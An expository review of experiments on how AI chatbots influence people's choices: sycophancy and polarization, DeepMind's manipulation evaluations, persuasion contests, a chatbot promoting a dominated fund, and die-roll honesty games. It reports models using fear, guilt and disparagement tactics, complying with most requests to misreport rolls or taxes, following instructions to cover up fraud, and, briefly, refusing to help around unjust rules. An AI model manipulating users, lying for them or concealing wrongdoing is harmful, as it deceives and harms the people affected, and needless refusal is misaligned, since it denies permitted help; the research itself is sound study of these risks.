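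Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed 249 researchers from economics, psychology, computer science and related fields. They described the experiment and its thirty tasks, and asked whether a chatbot similar to ChatGPT would be sycophantic. About 85% correctly said yes. Respondents then predicted how chats with such a chatbot would change the polarization of choices, on a scale from −0.8 to +0.8 standard deviations, and 82.3% of all respondents predicted an increase. Senior and junior researchers gave similar answers, as did economists and computer scientists.

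Even among those who expected the chatbot to depolarize choices, most had a different mechanism in mind. Nearly three-quarters of them thought sycophancy would backfire. Only six of the 249 predicted both that the chatbot would depolarize choices and that sycophancy alone would polarize them.

The experts therefore correctly predicted what the chatbot would write but not what people would do after reading it. The panel that had expected large bonuses to improve reasoning in Nairobi made a similar mistake. Both groups knew of a real factor but misjudged how much it would matter relative to others. Measuring a model's effect on people seems more reliable than relying on intuition about the model's behaviour.

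But the survey does not show that such intuition is worthless. Respondents were introduced to sycophancy before they predicted its consequences, which may have drawn their attention away from the useful information in a chat. They also earned no reward for accuracy on the main prediction. In an optional last part, 110 respondents predicted the effect in individual tasks for a chance at a $100 gift card, and their average forecast was +0.08 SD. Many experts expected a small effect with the wrong sign, which is a milder error than the 82.3% suggests.

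Most of these experts predicted that sycophancy would matter in decisions about marbles and fuel-efficient cars, which also answers a possible objection to the experiment, that nobody should have expected it to.

### Why the tasks were fixed in advance

If Conlon and Schwardmann had been free to choose a single task, their choice could have determined their conclusion. An experiment on coffee prices alone would have suggested that AI advice polarizes consumers, while an experiment on any of the ten tasks with a significant effect in the other direction would have suggested the opposite. Preregistration and honest analysis would not have prevented this, because a researcher can still choose a task that she expects to work or that worked in a pilot. Conlon and Schwardmann call this game hacking and cite Niederle (2025), in *Experiments*, a guide to designing and reading economic experiments.

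Using a whole existing collection of tasks removes most of that freedom. Enke and colleagues built their collection of 31 tasks to study how strongly choices respond to changes in things like wages, prices and interest rates. Outside experts proposed ten of the tasks, the researchers selected another ten after consulting experts, and they designed the other eleven themselves. Conlon and Schwardmann used every task but one, which Enke and colleagues had treated as a special case.

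A fixed list of tasks still reflects the interests of the people who drew it up. These tasks represent what behavioural economists study, and have little in common with quarrels between friends or questions of political conviction. Conlon and Schwardmann accept that sycophancy may have stronger effects on decisions that touch someone's identity or pride. The average of −0.216 SD was calculated over this list, and a different list could produce a different figure.

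### When the chatbot supplies the evidence

Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, reached a less reassuring result with a puzzle that the psychologist Peter Wason introduced in 1960. Participants see the numbers 2, 4 and 6 and try to discover the rule behind them, which in this version was that all three numbers are even. Many people guess something narrower, such as even numbers that go up by two. Over three rounds, 557 participants stated their guess and rated how likely it was to be right. Between rounds, the AI showed them a new set of three numbers.

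The AI may choose numbers to suit the participant's guess. Suppose there are 100 possible sets of even numbers, ten of which go up by two. After seeing 2-4-6, a participant is 80% sure that the rule is even numbers that go up by two, rather than any even numbers. She tells the AI her guess, and it shows her 8-10-12. If she assumes that the AI picked at random from the sets that the true rule allows, this set had a one-in-ten chance of appearing under the narrow rule and a one-in-a-hundred chance under the broad one. Her odds on the narrow rule therefore rise from 4 to 1 to 40 to 1, which makes her about 98% sure of it. Her reasoning would be correct if the AI had picked at random, but it picked a set that fit her guess. A set drawn at random from all 100 would have contradicted her guess nine times out of ten.

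Batista and Griffiths prove a general version of this. They assume that people state each rule in proportion to how strongly they believe it, and that the AI always picks examples from the rule they state. The average belief in each rule then does not change, so the group gets no closer to the truth even though individuals grow more certain. In the example, 82% of people become 98% sure of the narrow rule and the other 18% drop it, so the average belief in it is still 80%.

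The experiment compared five kinds of AI feedback:

| Feedback | Found the rule |
|---|---|
| Standard GPT-5.1 behaviour | 5.9% |
| Numbers that fit the participant's guess | 8.4% |
| Praise and agreement, with no instruction about the numbers | 11.8% |
| Numbers that contradict the guess | 14.1% |
| Random even numbers | 29.5% |

On a 100-point scale, confidence rose by 5.4 points with standard GPT-5.1 and by 9.5 points when the numbers fitted the guess. It fell by 20.6 points when they contradicted the guess and by 56.8 points when they were random.

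The main evidence against the standard chatbot comes from an exploratory comparison with random numbers. The difference between confirming and contradicting a guess (8.4% versus 14.1%) could be due to chance. Participants who received praise did no worse than those with standard GPT-5.1, which suggests that the choice of numbers mattered more than the tone. That fits Conlon and Schwardmann's finding that flattering language predicted choices least.

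The two studies paid participants differently. Batista and Griffiths paid $1.10 for taking part and mention no bonus for finding the rule, so theirs is not a paid experiment in the sense used here. A bonus might have made people more careful, but the lack of one is unlikely to explain the contrast with Conlon and Schwardmann, because results differed widely across Batista and Griffiths's five groups even though all were paid the same.

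The comparison group matters more. All five groups in the rule-finding experiment used an AI, so it doesn't show how many people would have found the rule without one. People who used the standard chatbot did worse than people given random evidence, but they may have done better or worse than people with no help. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that sycophantic AI made people less willing to repair a conflict, but Conlon and Schwardmann point out that it compared that AI with one prompted to be the opposite. Without their own control group, Conlon and Schwardmann would have seen only that the more sycophantic chatbot left choices 0.18 SD further apart than the baseline chatbot did, and they would probably have concluded that sycophantic advice polarizes people.

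The most important difference is probably how much of the evidence the chatbot controlled. In the thirty decision tasks, participants had the relevant facts on the screen before the chat began, so a sycophantic chatbot could leave out an argument but could not hide the 10% risk of losing a gift. In the number puzzle, the only new evidence came from the AI, and participants could not tell what it had left out. The puzzle also makes confirming examples unusually misleading, because every example of the narrow rule also fits the true one. One well-suited task can test a mechanism, which is why Batista and Griffiths chose the puzzle, but estimating the average effect of AI advice requires many tasks.

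Confidence rose in both studies, with the more sycophantic chatbot in one and with confirming numbers in the other. To find out why their other results differ, researchers could repeat the number puzzle with a bonus for finding the rule and add two groups without AI. One group would receive no new numbers, and the other would propose its own and learn whether they fit the rule.

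## Experiments on persuasion and manipulation with money at stake

Conlon and Schwardmann instructed their chatbots to help the user, though one used more flattery. In persuasion experiments, researchers give the chatbot a different goal, such as winning support for a policy or steering an investor towards a particular fund. Money can enter these experiments in three ways.

Researchers can pay the persuader for succeeding. This matters when they compare AI with people, because a person with nothing to gain may not try very hard. But if only the persuader's pay depends on the outcome, the target's answer is still a self-report. Researchers can also make the target lose money if she accepts a false claim, which gives her a reason to resist and measures her mistake in money. Or they can ask her to give money away, which shows whether she will act on what she now says she believes. Some experiments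 combine these designs.

### Google DeepMind's nine studies

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) tested Google's Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people. It defines manipulation as influence that bypasses a person's reasoning, for instance by exploiting a bias or misrepresenting the facts. Its nine studies covered public policy, finance and health, each in the United States, the United Kingdom and India.

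Participants gave a first opinion, learned more about the topic and gave a final opinion. They then had two chances to act on that opinion, only one of which cost money. In the policy task, they judged a proposal under debate in their country. They could then sign a petition and give some or all of a bonus ($3 in the US) to a non-profit that shared their final view.

In the finance task, participants divided an imaginary $1,000 between a stable fund and a risky one. After locking in this strategy, they could ask to see a financial adviser. They received an extra $1, which they could keep or invest in the strategy. An invested dollar would double if the strategy did well and halve if it did badly.

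In the health task, participants compared two food supplements, one stronger and the other less likely to cause side effects. They could ask to consult a health adviser, and they could trade between 20% and 100% of their bonus for a three- to seven-day trial. Participants believed all these choices had real consequences, but the non-profits, funds and supplements were fictional.

About a third of participants in each task chatted with a version of Gemini that had a covert goal, such as winning support for the policy. It was instructed not to deceive or invent facts, and its prompt didn't mention manipulative tactics. Another third chatted with a version instructed to pursue its goal with specific manipulative tactics. The rest had no AI and turned over cards that favoured one side, such as six arguments for the policy. The experiment therefore compares a persuasive chat with one-sided reading,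 not with balanced information or no information.

### What moved and what did not

Akbulut and colleagues report their results as odds ratios. With the tactics prompt, 713 people invested at least part of their extra dollar and 431 did not, so the odds of investing were 713/431, or 1.65. With the cards, 531 invested and 489 did not, so the odds were 1.09. Dividing the first odds by the second gives an odds ratio of about 1.52, where 1 would mean no difference. The share who invested was 62% with the tactics prompt and 52% with the cards, so people were about a fifth more likely to invest with the tactics prompt, not 52% more likely, as the odds ratio might suggest.

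The counts in the paper's appendix translate into these percentages:

| Outcome | Cards | Covert goal only | Told to use tactics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy: strengthened first opinion | 47% | 55% | 56% |
| Policy: switched sides | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Policy: signed petition | 34% | 39% | 40% |
| Policy: donated | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| Finance: strengthened first preference | 17% | 42% | 49% |
| Finance: switched funds | 35% | 62% | 65% |
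| Finance: asked for adviser | 17% | 19% | 20% |
| Finance: invested bonus | 52% | 60% | 62% |
| Health: strengthened first preference | 58% | 50% | 59% |
| Health: switched supplements | 46% | 41% | 55% |
| Health: asked for adviser | 20% | 21% | 21% |
| Health: paid for trial | 10% | 10% | 11% |

The rows for strengthened opinions include only people who started neutral or on the side the chatbot or cards favoured. The rows for switching include only people who started on the other side.

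Beliefs differed significantly between the groups in all three subjects, but the chatbot was not always more persuasive. In the health task, people who chatted with the covert-goal version were less likely to strengthen their preference than people who read the cards. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that Gemini's safeguards on health topics made it dull to talk to, and participants rated it as more repetitive and less knowledgeable in that task. The health cards were also unusually persuasive, perhaps because they were written as reviews by other users.

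Monetary choices differed significantly only in finance. The policy result is inconclusive because few people donated in any group. The odds ratio for donating was 1.25 with either prompt, with a margin of error from just under 1 to almost 1.6, which includes both no effect and an effect as large as the one in finance.

The finance result is hard to interpret as harm. An invested dollar could gain $1 or lose 50 cents, so investing made money on average unless a bad result was at least twice as likely as a good one. People who had talked through the funds may have invested because they understood them better. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that the chat let people engage more deeply with the technical details.

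In the policy chats, the only ones scored for manipulative tactics, 30.3% of replies contained at least one of eight such tactics when the model was prompted to use them, compared with 8.8% when it was given only a covert goal. The most common tactics were appealing to fear, appealing to guilt and disparaging another group. Another language model scored the replies. It was right on 95% of clear cases but agreed with human raters on only 57% of a set chosen to be difficult, so the exact rates are uncertain.

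Despite this gap, the two prompts had nearly the same effect on people in the policy task. Across all three subjects, their effects differed significantly in three of twelve comparisons, all about beliefs. Telling the model to manipulate therefore had little effect beyond that of giving it a side to argue. The number of tactics is also a poor predictor of success within chats, where some tactics went with more belief change and others with less.

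### Use in model cards

A model card is a document in which a developer describes a model and summarizes its tests. Akbulut and colleagues say their paper describes the methods behind the manipulation results in the Gemini 3 Pro model card. The paper adds tactic rates and detailed results by subject and country. Google DeepMind (2026) says these evaluations are the foundation of its testing for harmful manipulation.

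In September 2025, a few months before Gemini 3 Pro came out, Google DeepMind (2025) added manipulation to its safety policy. It introduced a "critical capability level", a threshold for models that someone could misuse to systematically change beliefs and behaviour and cause severe harm. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) lists manipulation as one of four main areas of severe risk, alongside cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and automated AI research.

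Few other safety tests of this kind measure what people do after talking to the model. But an odds ratio for investing a dollar doesn't measure how close a model is to causing severe harm. The ratio also depends on the comparison group, and would have been lower for the same model if that group's cards had been more persuasive.

### Quizzes with a paid persuader

Comparing a chatbot with cards doesn't show whether the chatbot persuades better than a person. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) found that earlier evidence on this question conflicted, with much of the variation between studies coming from differences in context. In many of those studies, the human persuaders had no financial reason to do well.

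In the main experiment of *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025), 888 people took a quiz of ten two-choice questions and earned money for correct answers. Some worked alone, while others chatted with one of 354 human persuaders or with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model from Anthropic. Persuaders were randomly assigned to argue for the right or wrong answer to each question. Human persuaders earned money when the quiz taker chose the answer they were promoting. Quiz takers knew that their partner might be a person or an AI and might not be helpful.

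People chose the answer the persuader promoted 67.5% of the time when the persuader was Claude and 59.9% of the time when it was a human. People working alone got 70.2% of the questions right. Accuracy rose to 82.4% with Claude and 78.0% with a human when the persuader argued for the right answer, and fell to 55.1% with Claude and 62.4% with a human when it argued for the wrong one. Averaged over both kinds of advice, people with Claude got about 69% right, almost the same as people alone, because a large gain from correct advice nearly offset a large loss from incorrect advice.

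Claude began about 13 percentage points ahead of the human persuaders, but its lead shrank by about one point with each question, mostly on questions where it argued for the wrong answer. Quiz takers who stayed confident of the right answer while Claude argued against it followed Claude less afterwards. Liu and colleagues suggest that they learned to discount an unreliable adviser, although this analysis was exploratory.

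The advantage also depended on the model. In a follow-up with DeepSeek v3, people followed the AI significantly more often than they had followed humans, but only when it argued for wrong answers. This comparison is weaker because the human persuaders came from the first experiment, so participants were not randomly assigned to a human or to DeepSeek.

### Experts with prizes to win

Liu and colleagues recruited their persuaders from the same online pool as their quiz takers, so their results don't show how AI compares with skilled persuaders. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, recruited skilled persuaders and offered them larger rewards. In three of their four experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal, chatted by text with a human or an AI without being told which, and then rated their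 agreement again. The AI persuaders were leading models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI.

The table shows how far each group of humans moved opinions on a 100-point scale, compared with a chat about a non-political topic, and how much further the AI moved them.

| Human persuaders | Pay | Change in opinion | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | £12 an hour, £10 bonus for the top tenth | 4.7 | 8.2 |
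| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | £24 an hour, about £8 per conversation, prizes of up to £1,000 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite competitive debaters | £30 an hour, about £8.50 per conversation, prizes of up to £1,000 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Professional canvassers | £140 an hour, prizes of up to £1,000 | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The bonus per conversation was £15 multiplied by the persuader's effectiveness relative to the AI, so someone half as effective earned £7.50. The debaters, who included four world champions, chose the topics and spent about eight paid hours researching them. Low effort is therefore unlikely to explain the AI's lead. The table can't show how much the bonuses helped, because the groups also differed in skill and preparation.

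Hackenburg and colleagues then gave 43 of the debaters about eight hours with a coaching tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place. The debaters improved by 1.0 point, which could be due to chance. The AI normally wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. Limiting the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed made more difference than the coaching, and it then did no better than the coached debaters.

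The slower AI also made fewer factual claims, about 12 per conversation instead of 37. Across the groups, the number of claims correlated closely with persuasion, and inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones. Liu and colleagues had linked Claude's success partly to words of extreme certainty, such as "completely", but Hackenburg and colleagues found that their AI persuaders used fewer such words than humans did. The AI's lead in these experiments seems to come from how much it can write in the time available. The lead might be smaller in spoken conversation, because saying 300 words takes an AI as long as it takes a person.

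The people whose opinions changed received about £12 an hour regardless of their answers, so these results are unincentivized self-reports. In a follow-up survey, typically ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero.

### Asking for a donation

In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The human persuaders were 18 canvassers from a company that had spent seven years raising money for the charity. They earned £140 an hour and competed for the same prizes, but received no share of the donations. The AI persuader was Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, which was instructed to explain what individual donations achieve.

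The canvassers raised the average gift by 6.6 pence and Claude raised it by 21.3 pence, compared with a chat about an unrelated topic. Most of the difference between Claude and the canvassers came from larger gifts. The share of people who gave anything was 6 percentage points higher with Claude than with the canvassers, and those who gave donated 12.9 pence more on average. When participants received another £1 about four and a half months later, neither the chat with Claude nor the chat with a canvasser had a detectable effect on how much they gave.

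This result differs from the weak effect on donations in Google DeepMind's policy task, perhaps because Claude asked for the donation directly, whereas Gemini argued about a policy and a non-profit asked for money afterwards. Changing people's opinions may do little to make them donate unless the conversation is about giving. The comparison groups also differed, since Google DeepMind's read one-sided arguments and Hackenburg and colleagues' had a neutral chat.

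The donations were real, but the sum was small and came from the researchers. As in the dictator game, giving more is not necessarily a better or worse decision.

### A fund that is worse in every market

It is usually hard to tell whether investment advice has harmed someone. If a chatbot talks someone into a risky fund, she may lose money, but she may also have been too cautious before. Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026), in *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, avoided this problem by offering two funds, one of which was certain to pay less than the other.

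Investors in their experiment received 100 units of play money in each of six periods, with 400 units worth £1. They first decided how much of each 100 to put into a stock index and how much to save. They saw the fees of two providers whose funds tracked that index only after making this decision. Provider A charged 2 units per purchase and 9% of the final value, while Provider B charged 6 units and 3%.

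If an investor puts *x* units into the index each period, her fund is worth

(*x* − purchase fee) × (1 − percentage fee) × *G*

at the end, where *G* depends only on how the index performs. With *x* = 45, provider A pays 43 × 0.91 × *G*, or about 39.1*G*, and provider B pays 39 × 0.97 × *G*, or about 37.8*G*. Since *G* is the same for both, A pays more whether the market soars or crashes. With *x* = 100, B pays more, 91.2*G* compared with 89.2*G*. The better provider changes between 66 and 67 units.

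Economists call an option dominated if another is better in every possible outcome. Nobody who wants more money should choose the dominated fund, whatever their attitude to risk, so Greubel and colleagues could count each such choice as a mistake. Liu and colleagues could also identify mistakes because their quiz questions had right answers. Choices between Google DeepMind's supplements can't be judged this way because each supplement had an advantage over the other.

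The chatbot, based on OpenAI's GPT-5 mini, had access to the investor's amount and both sets of fees, and promoted a randomly chosen provider. In one version, investors learned that the chatbot came from their bank and that another participant, who represented the bank, would receive a bonus depending on the investor's choice. Other investors chatted with human advisers, who earned £2.50 if the investor chose the provider they were promoting. Of the 3,700 people in the final sample, 2,300 were investors, and the rest were advisers or represented the bank.

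Without advice, 63.7% of investors chose the better fund. With advice, the shares were:

| Source of advice | Promoting the better fund | Promoting the worse fund |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot, neutral presentation | 87.2% | 34.4% |
| Chatbot from the investor's bank | 90.0% | 35.2% |
| Paid lay adviser | 80.1% | 48.8% |
| Paid professional adviser | 82.2% | 38.4% |

The most reliable result is the gap of 53 percentage points between the neutral chatbot's two figures, because it rests on random assignment. Greubel and colleagues tested the sources of advice on different days, so comparisons between them could partly reflect who signed up, although adjusting for participants' characteristics hardly changes the main estimates. The chatbot's lead over lay advisers is large, but its lead over professionals is less certain because only 200 investors received professional advice and the difference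 was not significant when the adviser promoted the worse fund.

Among investors who received no advice, 63.7% chose the better fund, but the share was 87.7% for those who had put at least 67 units into the index and 28.1% for those who had put in less. Many people may have picked the lower percentage fee, which is the right choice only for larger amounts. When the neutral chatbot promoted the worse fund, the share of larger investors who chose correctly fell to 48.4%. The chatbot talked many people out of a good choice, but some of them had probably made that choice by a rule of thumb rather than by working out the fees.

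Under the experiment's payment formula, choosing the wrong fund cost even the investors with the most to lose less than 9 pence on average, so they had little reason to check the chatbot's arithmetic. Higher stakes might make some people more careful, although the Nairobi experiments suggest that financial incentives do little to help people who don't know how to do the calculation.

Telling investors about the bank's interest did not weaken the chatbot's influence. In a press release from the University of Bayreuth (2026), Herweg argued that transparency about the use of AI is not enough and that providers should have to align the AI's advice with customers' interests. The experiment supports the first point only for vague disclosure. Investors knew that the bank could gain from their choice but not which fund would earn it the bonus, so they couldn't tell which way to correct for the bias.

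## Games about honesty when people take advice from AI or delegate to it

Lies are hard to count because people who lie for money have a reason to hide it. Economists therefore measure lying with a game in which nobody can catch an individual liar, but lying still shows up in the group's results.

### The die-roll task

A participant rolls a die in private and reports the number. She earns more for higher numbers, for instance £0.50 for a one and £3 for a six, and she can report a six whatever she rolled. A reported six doesn't show whether she lied, because about one in six honest people also roll a six.

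In a large group, honest reports would average about (1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5 + 6) / 6 = 3.5, and about 16.7% of them would be sixes. If a group averages 4.5, its members have overstated their rolls by about one point on average, which is worth 50p per person at these rates.

The average alone doesn't show how many people lied. Suppose that a fraction *f* of the group reports a six regardless of the roll and everyone else is honest. The average report is then

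3.5(1 − *f*) + 6*f* = 3.5 + 2.5*f*,

so an average of 4.5 means that *f* is 0.4. A sixth of those people really did roll a six, which leaves a third of the group lying, and half of all reports would be sixes. If people instead added only one point to their roll, the average could not exceed 4.33 even if everyone with less than a six did it. Researchers can therefore use the share of sixes to judge whether people told big lies or small ones.

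### Advice to be honest or to lie

*Corrupted by Algorithms?* (Leib, Köbis and colleagues, 2023) used this task to test whether AI advice can make people less honest. The researchers first asked 367 people to write advice for someone about to report a die roll. Some writers could earn £3 if their reader reported honestly, and others if their reader reported a six. The researchers then trained GPT-J, a small open-source language model, on these texts to produce both kinds of advice. After screening the human and AI texts for clarity, they kept 20 of each kind from each source.

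Another 1,817 people read one of these texts, or none, and then did the task for between £0.50 and £3, with a random 10% receiving the money. About half the readers knew whether a person or an AI had written their advice. The rest knew only that the chance of each was 50%, and their results were:

| Advice | Average report | Share of sixes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.99 | 20.7% |
| Be honest, from AI | 4.01 | 21.9% |
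| Be honest, from a person | 3.93 | 19.3% |
| Lie, from AI | 4.60 | 32.4% |
| Lie, from a person | 4.59 | 38.9% |
| *If everyone were honest* | *3.50* | *16.7%* |

The AI's advice to lie raised the average report by 0.61 points, or about 0.4 SD, to 4.60. Its advice to be honest had no detectable effect, even though people without advice exaggerated by about half a point, which left room for more honest reports. Most of the lies after dishonest AI advice were probably modest. If everyone who lied had claimed a six, an average of 4.60 would have required about 53% of reports to be sixes, but only 32% were.

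Telling people that the advice came from an AI did not reduce the effect of dishonest advice. Those who knew reported an average of 4.62 after reading it, almost the same as those who didn't know. Readers who had not been told the source guessed it correctly half the time when Leib and colleagues asked them to, with a chance of winning £1.

GPT-J had learned from the human texts, and the same screening removed weak texts from both sets, so it is less surprising that AI and human advice had similar effects. The experiment is a better test of whether the AI label matters than of whether AI advice corrupts people more than human advice does.

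Advice to lie may work because it gives people an excuse. Among readers who knew the source, those who had read dishonest advice rated over-reporting as more justifiable (41 versus 28 on a 100-point scale) and more common than those who had read honest advice did. But readers gave these ratings after reporting their rolls, so they may have been justifying what they had just done.

An earlier version of the experiment, *The corruptive force of AI-generated advice* (2021), used the older model GPT-2. Participants reported 4.99 on average after dishonest advice from GPT-2 and 4.22 without advice. Deer, Krishna and Zhang (2025), in *Replication Report*, reanalysed the data from the published experiment and confirmed its main results, but did not test new participants.

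Later studies have compared AI and human advisers in other decisions. *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026) cites one in which the source of advice affected how people assigned responsibility but not whether they paid to punish selfish behaviour, and another in which human advice made people more generous than AI advice did. The paper's own experiment used live chats about a charitable donation instead of fixed texts, and neither kind of adviser significantly changed how much people gave.

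### What people ask a machine to do

Someone who takes dishonest advice still has to tell the lie herself, while someone who delegates the report has a person or a machine tell it for her. Delegating to AI could increase cheating because people may request lies they would not tell themselves, or because AI may carry out requests that a human would refuse. *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) measured these effects separately.

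In the first study, 597 Americans reported ten die rolls and earned one cent per point reported. The rolls appeared on a screen, so the researchers could check every report, and people tend to be more honest when that is possible. Everyone saw the same rolls, which added up to 35, so honest reporting earned 35 cents. Claiming ten sixes earned 60 cents, so lying could add at most 25 cents.

One group reported the rolls themselves. The other three had to delegate the reports to a simple program, each through a different interface:

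| Method of reporting | What counted as honest | Share who were honest |
|---|---|---|
| Report the rolls yourself | Every report matches the roll | 95% |
| Write a rule for each number | Every rule gives the true number | 75% |
| Choose one of three sets of example reports to train the program | Choosing the accurate set | 50% |
| Set a seven-point dial between accuracy and profit | Choosing "maximize accuracy" | 15% |

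Köbis and colleagues had predicted that people would cheat more if they didn't have to spell out the lie. Writing a rule such as "if the die shows a two, report a six" means stating exactly what is false, while turning a dial towards profit leaves the details to the program. This does not explain the drop in honesty from 95% to 75% with written rules, which the researchers had not expected. Delegation itself may make people less careful about honesty, or some participants may have found the rules confusing.

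In *Tempted to cheat?*, an interview published by the Max Planck Institute for Human Development, the researchers contrast the 5% of people who cheated when reporting for themselves with the more than 80% who cheated when using the dial. That comparison exaggerates the difference, because the two figures do not measure quite the same thing. Six of the dial's seven settings counted as cheating, so a person who picked one at random would have counted as honest only 14% of the time. Someone who chose a middle setting may have wanted a compromise without realizing that it would produce false reports. The main findings still held when the researchers analysed the size of the reports instead, and changing the labels on the dial made little difference, so the evidence that vague goals increase cheating is strong.

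In a second study, 801 people could choose whether to delegate. About half did, whichever interface they had, although the researchers had expected more people to delegate when the interface made it easier to cheat without saying so. Honesty rates among those who delegated were similar to the rates in the first study, but people who choose to delegate may differ from those who don't.

The researchers then asked 390 people to write instructions in ordinary language, one set for a human and one for an AI model. About a quarter of the instructions were meant to request some cheating, according to the people who wrote them. That is close to the rate with written rules and far below the rate with the dial. People did not request significantly more cheating from the AI than from the human. The way people gave instructions affected their requests more than whether the recipient was a human or an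 AI.

### Whether the machine complies

Another 975 people carried out the written instructions. They could earn up to 50 cents by reporting what the instructions' author wanted, so refusing to lie could cost them money. GPT-4 received the same instructions, and both it and the people almost always obeyed requests for honest reports. When the author wanted a six every time, GPT-4 nearly always complied, while many people reported the true rolls. The difference remained when people received instructions written for a machine and GPT-4 received instructions written for people, so the wording does not explain it.

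The researchers repeated the experiment with a tax game in which cheating had a victim. Participants earned money by sorting numbers and then declared their income, and 35% of the declared amount went to the Red Cross. Across the two games, people complied with about 25% to 40% of requests to cheat fully. Four AI models complied with about 95% of such requests in the die-roll game and 60% in the tax game. The models may have been more cautious about taxes because the topic is tied to familiar laws and moral rules.

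In the tax game, people also asked a machine to declare slightly less of their income than they asked a human to declare (82.9% versus 85.0% on average). This result is less certain than the difference in compliance, because independent raters saw no difference between the two sets of instructions and the researchers had excluded 257 of the 993 people they recruited, whose instructions made no sense for the task.

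Köbis and colleagues also tried to stop the models from cheating by adding one of three messages to either the system prompt or the end of the user's instructions. A general message said that dishonesty violates principles of fairness and integrity. A more specific one said that misreporting a die roll is dishonest, and the strictest prohibited misreporting under any circumstances.

Without a message against cheating, GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet complied with 98% of the requests for full cheating in the die-roll game, and Llama 3.3 complied with 79%. GPT-4 mostly stopped complying under all six combinations of message and position. The other three models kept complying in most cases unless the strict prohibition came at the end of the user's instructions. That safeguard is hard to use in practice because a developer would have to anticipate each form of cheating and write a ban for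 it, and a user who wants to cheat has no reason to add one.

These models came out in 2023 and 2024, and their behaviour in a die-roll game is a poor guide to how they handle more serious requests. *I must delete the evidence* (2026) tested how 16 models responded to instructions to protect a company's profits by covering up fraud and violence, with no human participants. Twelve followed the criminal instructions in at least half of the experiments. The four that resisted were OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5.2 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, yet this last model had almost always lied about dice. More resistance is not always better, since *Blind Refusal* (2026) describes models that refuse to help users get around rules even when the rules are unjust or absurd.

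### What people think an AI should do with their money

Whether people accept an AI's decisions depends partly on what they consider appropriate. In 2013, the economists Erin Krupka and Roberto Weber introduced a way to measure what people think the shared rule is, which asking for their own opinions would not show. Participants rate how socially appropriate an action is and earn a bonus if their rating matches the one most other participants gave.

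Suppose a participant sees nothing wrong with keeping £8 out of £10 but expects most people to call it "very socially inappropriate". She has to give that answer to earn the bonus. If everyone reasons this way, the most common answer reveals a social norm, meaning a shared belief about what people ought to do. But because the bonus depends only on matching other people's answers, participants could also earn it by all ticking the first box, if they expected one another to do so. The method works only if the norm is the most obvious thing to agree on.

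*Do people expect different behavior from large language models* (Niszczota and Antoniou, 2026) used this method with 1,153 people in the United Kingdom. Participants rated all eleven ways to divide £10 in whole pounds in a dictator game. Half rated divisions made by a person, and half rated divisions that a person had delegated to a language model. Participants earned £0.75 for taking part and another £0.50 if their rating of one randomly chosen division matched the most common rating in their group. Each rating was therefore worth at most about 4.5p in expectation.

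Both groups considered an equal split the most appropriate, so people seem to think an AI should divide money the way a person should. But people rated eight of the eleven divisions, every gift from £0 to £7, as less appropriate when the model made them. The largest difference, for a gift of £4, was 0.21 points on a scale from −1 to 1, or about a third of the distance between neighbouring answers.

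People may suspect that someone who delegates a selfish decision is trying to avoid blame. That would explain why the difference in ratings was larger for selfish divisions than for generous ones, but not why people also gave lower ratings to the equal split when it was delegated. They may have disliked handing such decisions to a machine, but that should also have lowered the ratings for gifts of £8 or more, which did not differ significantly.

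In a second experiment, 1,505 Americans judged how appropriate different choices were in the ultimatum game. They thought it more appropriate to reject a model's offer than a person's, but the difference was significant only for offers of more than half the money. They did not think it less appropriate for a model to reject an unfair offer on someone's behalf. People therefore seem more willing to let AI reject unfair offers than to let it make offers.

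*Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions* measured how often people delegate, which norms don't show. Participants could secretly let a model decide for them in economic games, and on average they did so about 41% of the time.

### What a questionnaire would miss and a die roll leaves out

In Leib and colleagues' experiment, participants followed AI advice as readily as human advice when it gave them a reason to take more money, although people in earlier surveys had said they disliked AI advice on moral matters. Participants also held themselves, not the adviser, mostly responsible for what they reported, so their answers alone would have been little evidence that the advice had changed their behaviour.

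Köbis and colleagues also found no clear pattern when they asked participants in the delegation experiments about guilt and responsibility, even though honesty varied widely between interfaces. After trying each option, 74% of participants in both the die-roll and tax games said they would rather do the task themselves in future. This suggests that keeping delegation optional could prevent some cheating, but participants were only stating a preference about a dull task worth a few cents.

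The die-roll task has predicted some everyday dishonesty, such as fare-dodging, reasonably well, but it leaves out much of what makes lying wrong or risky. Cheaters take money only from a research budget. In the tax game, a charity receives less when people cheat, but neither game has fines or colleagues who might think less of a cheat or join in. These omissions matter especially for delegation, because outside the laboratory a written instruction to a chatbot could become evidence against the person who gave it. Participants with 25 cents to gain did not have to consider that risk.

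## Changing one trait of a model and checking that only it changed

Many of the experiments so far compare two versions of a chatbot and attribute any difference in people's choices to the trait the researchers changed. Random assignment makes the groups of people comparable, but the chatbots may still differ in other ways. For example, if a warmer chatbot also makes more mistakes, people may choose differently because of the mistakes rather than the warmth.

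Researchers usually change a trait by adding an instruction to the system prompt, assigning the model a side to favour, altering its internal activity while it writes, or retraining it on examples.

### Adding a sentence to the system prompt

To make their chatbot more sycophantic, Conlon and Schwardmann added the line "Help them feel confident in the way they're leaning and the reasons they provide."

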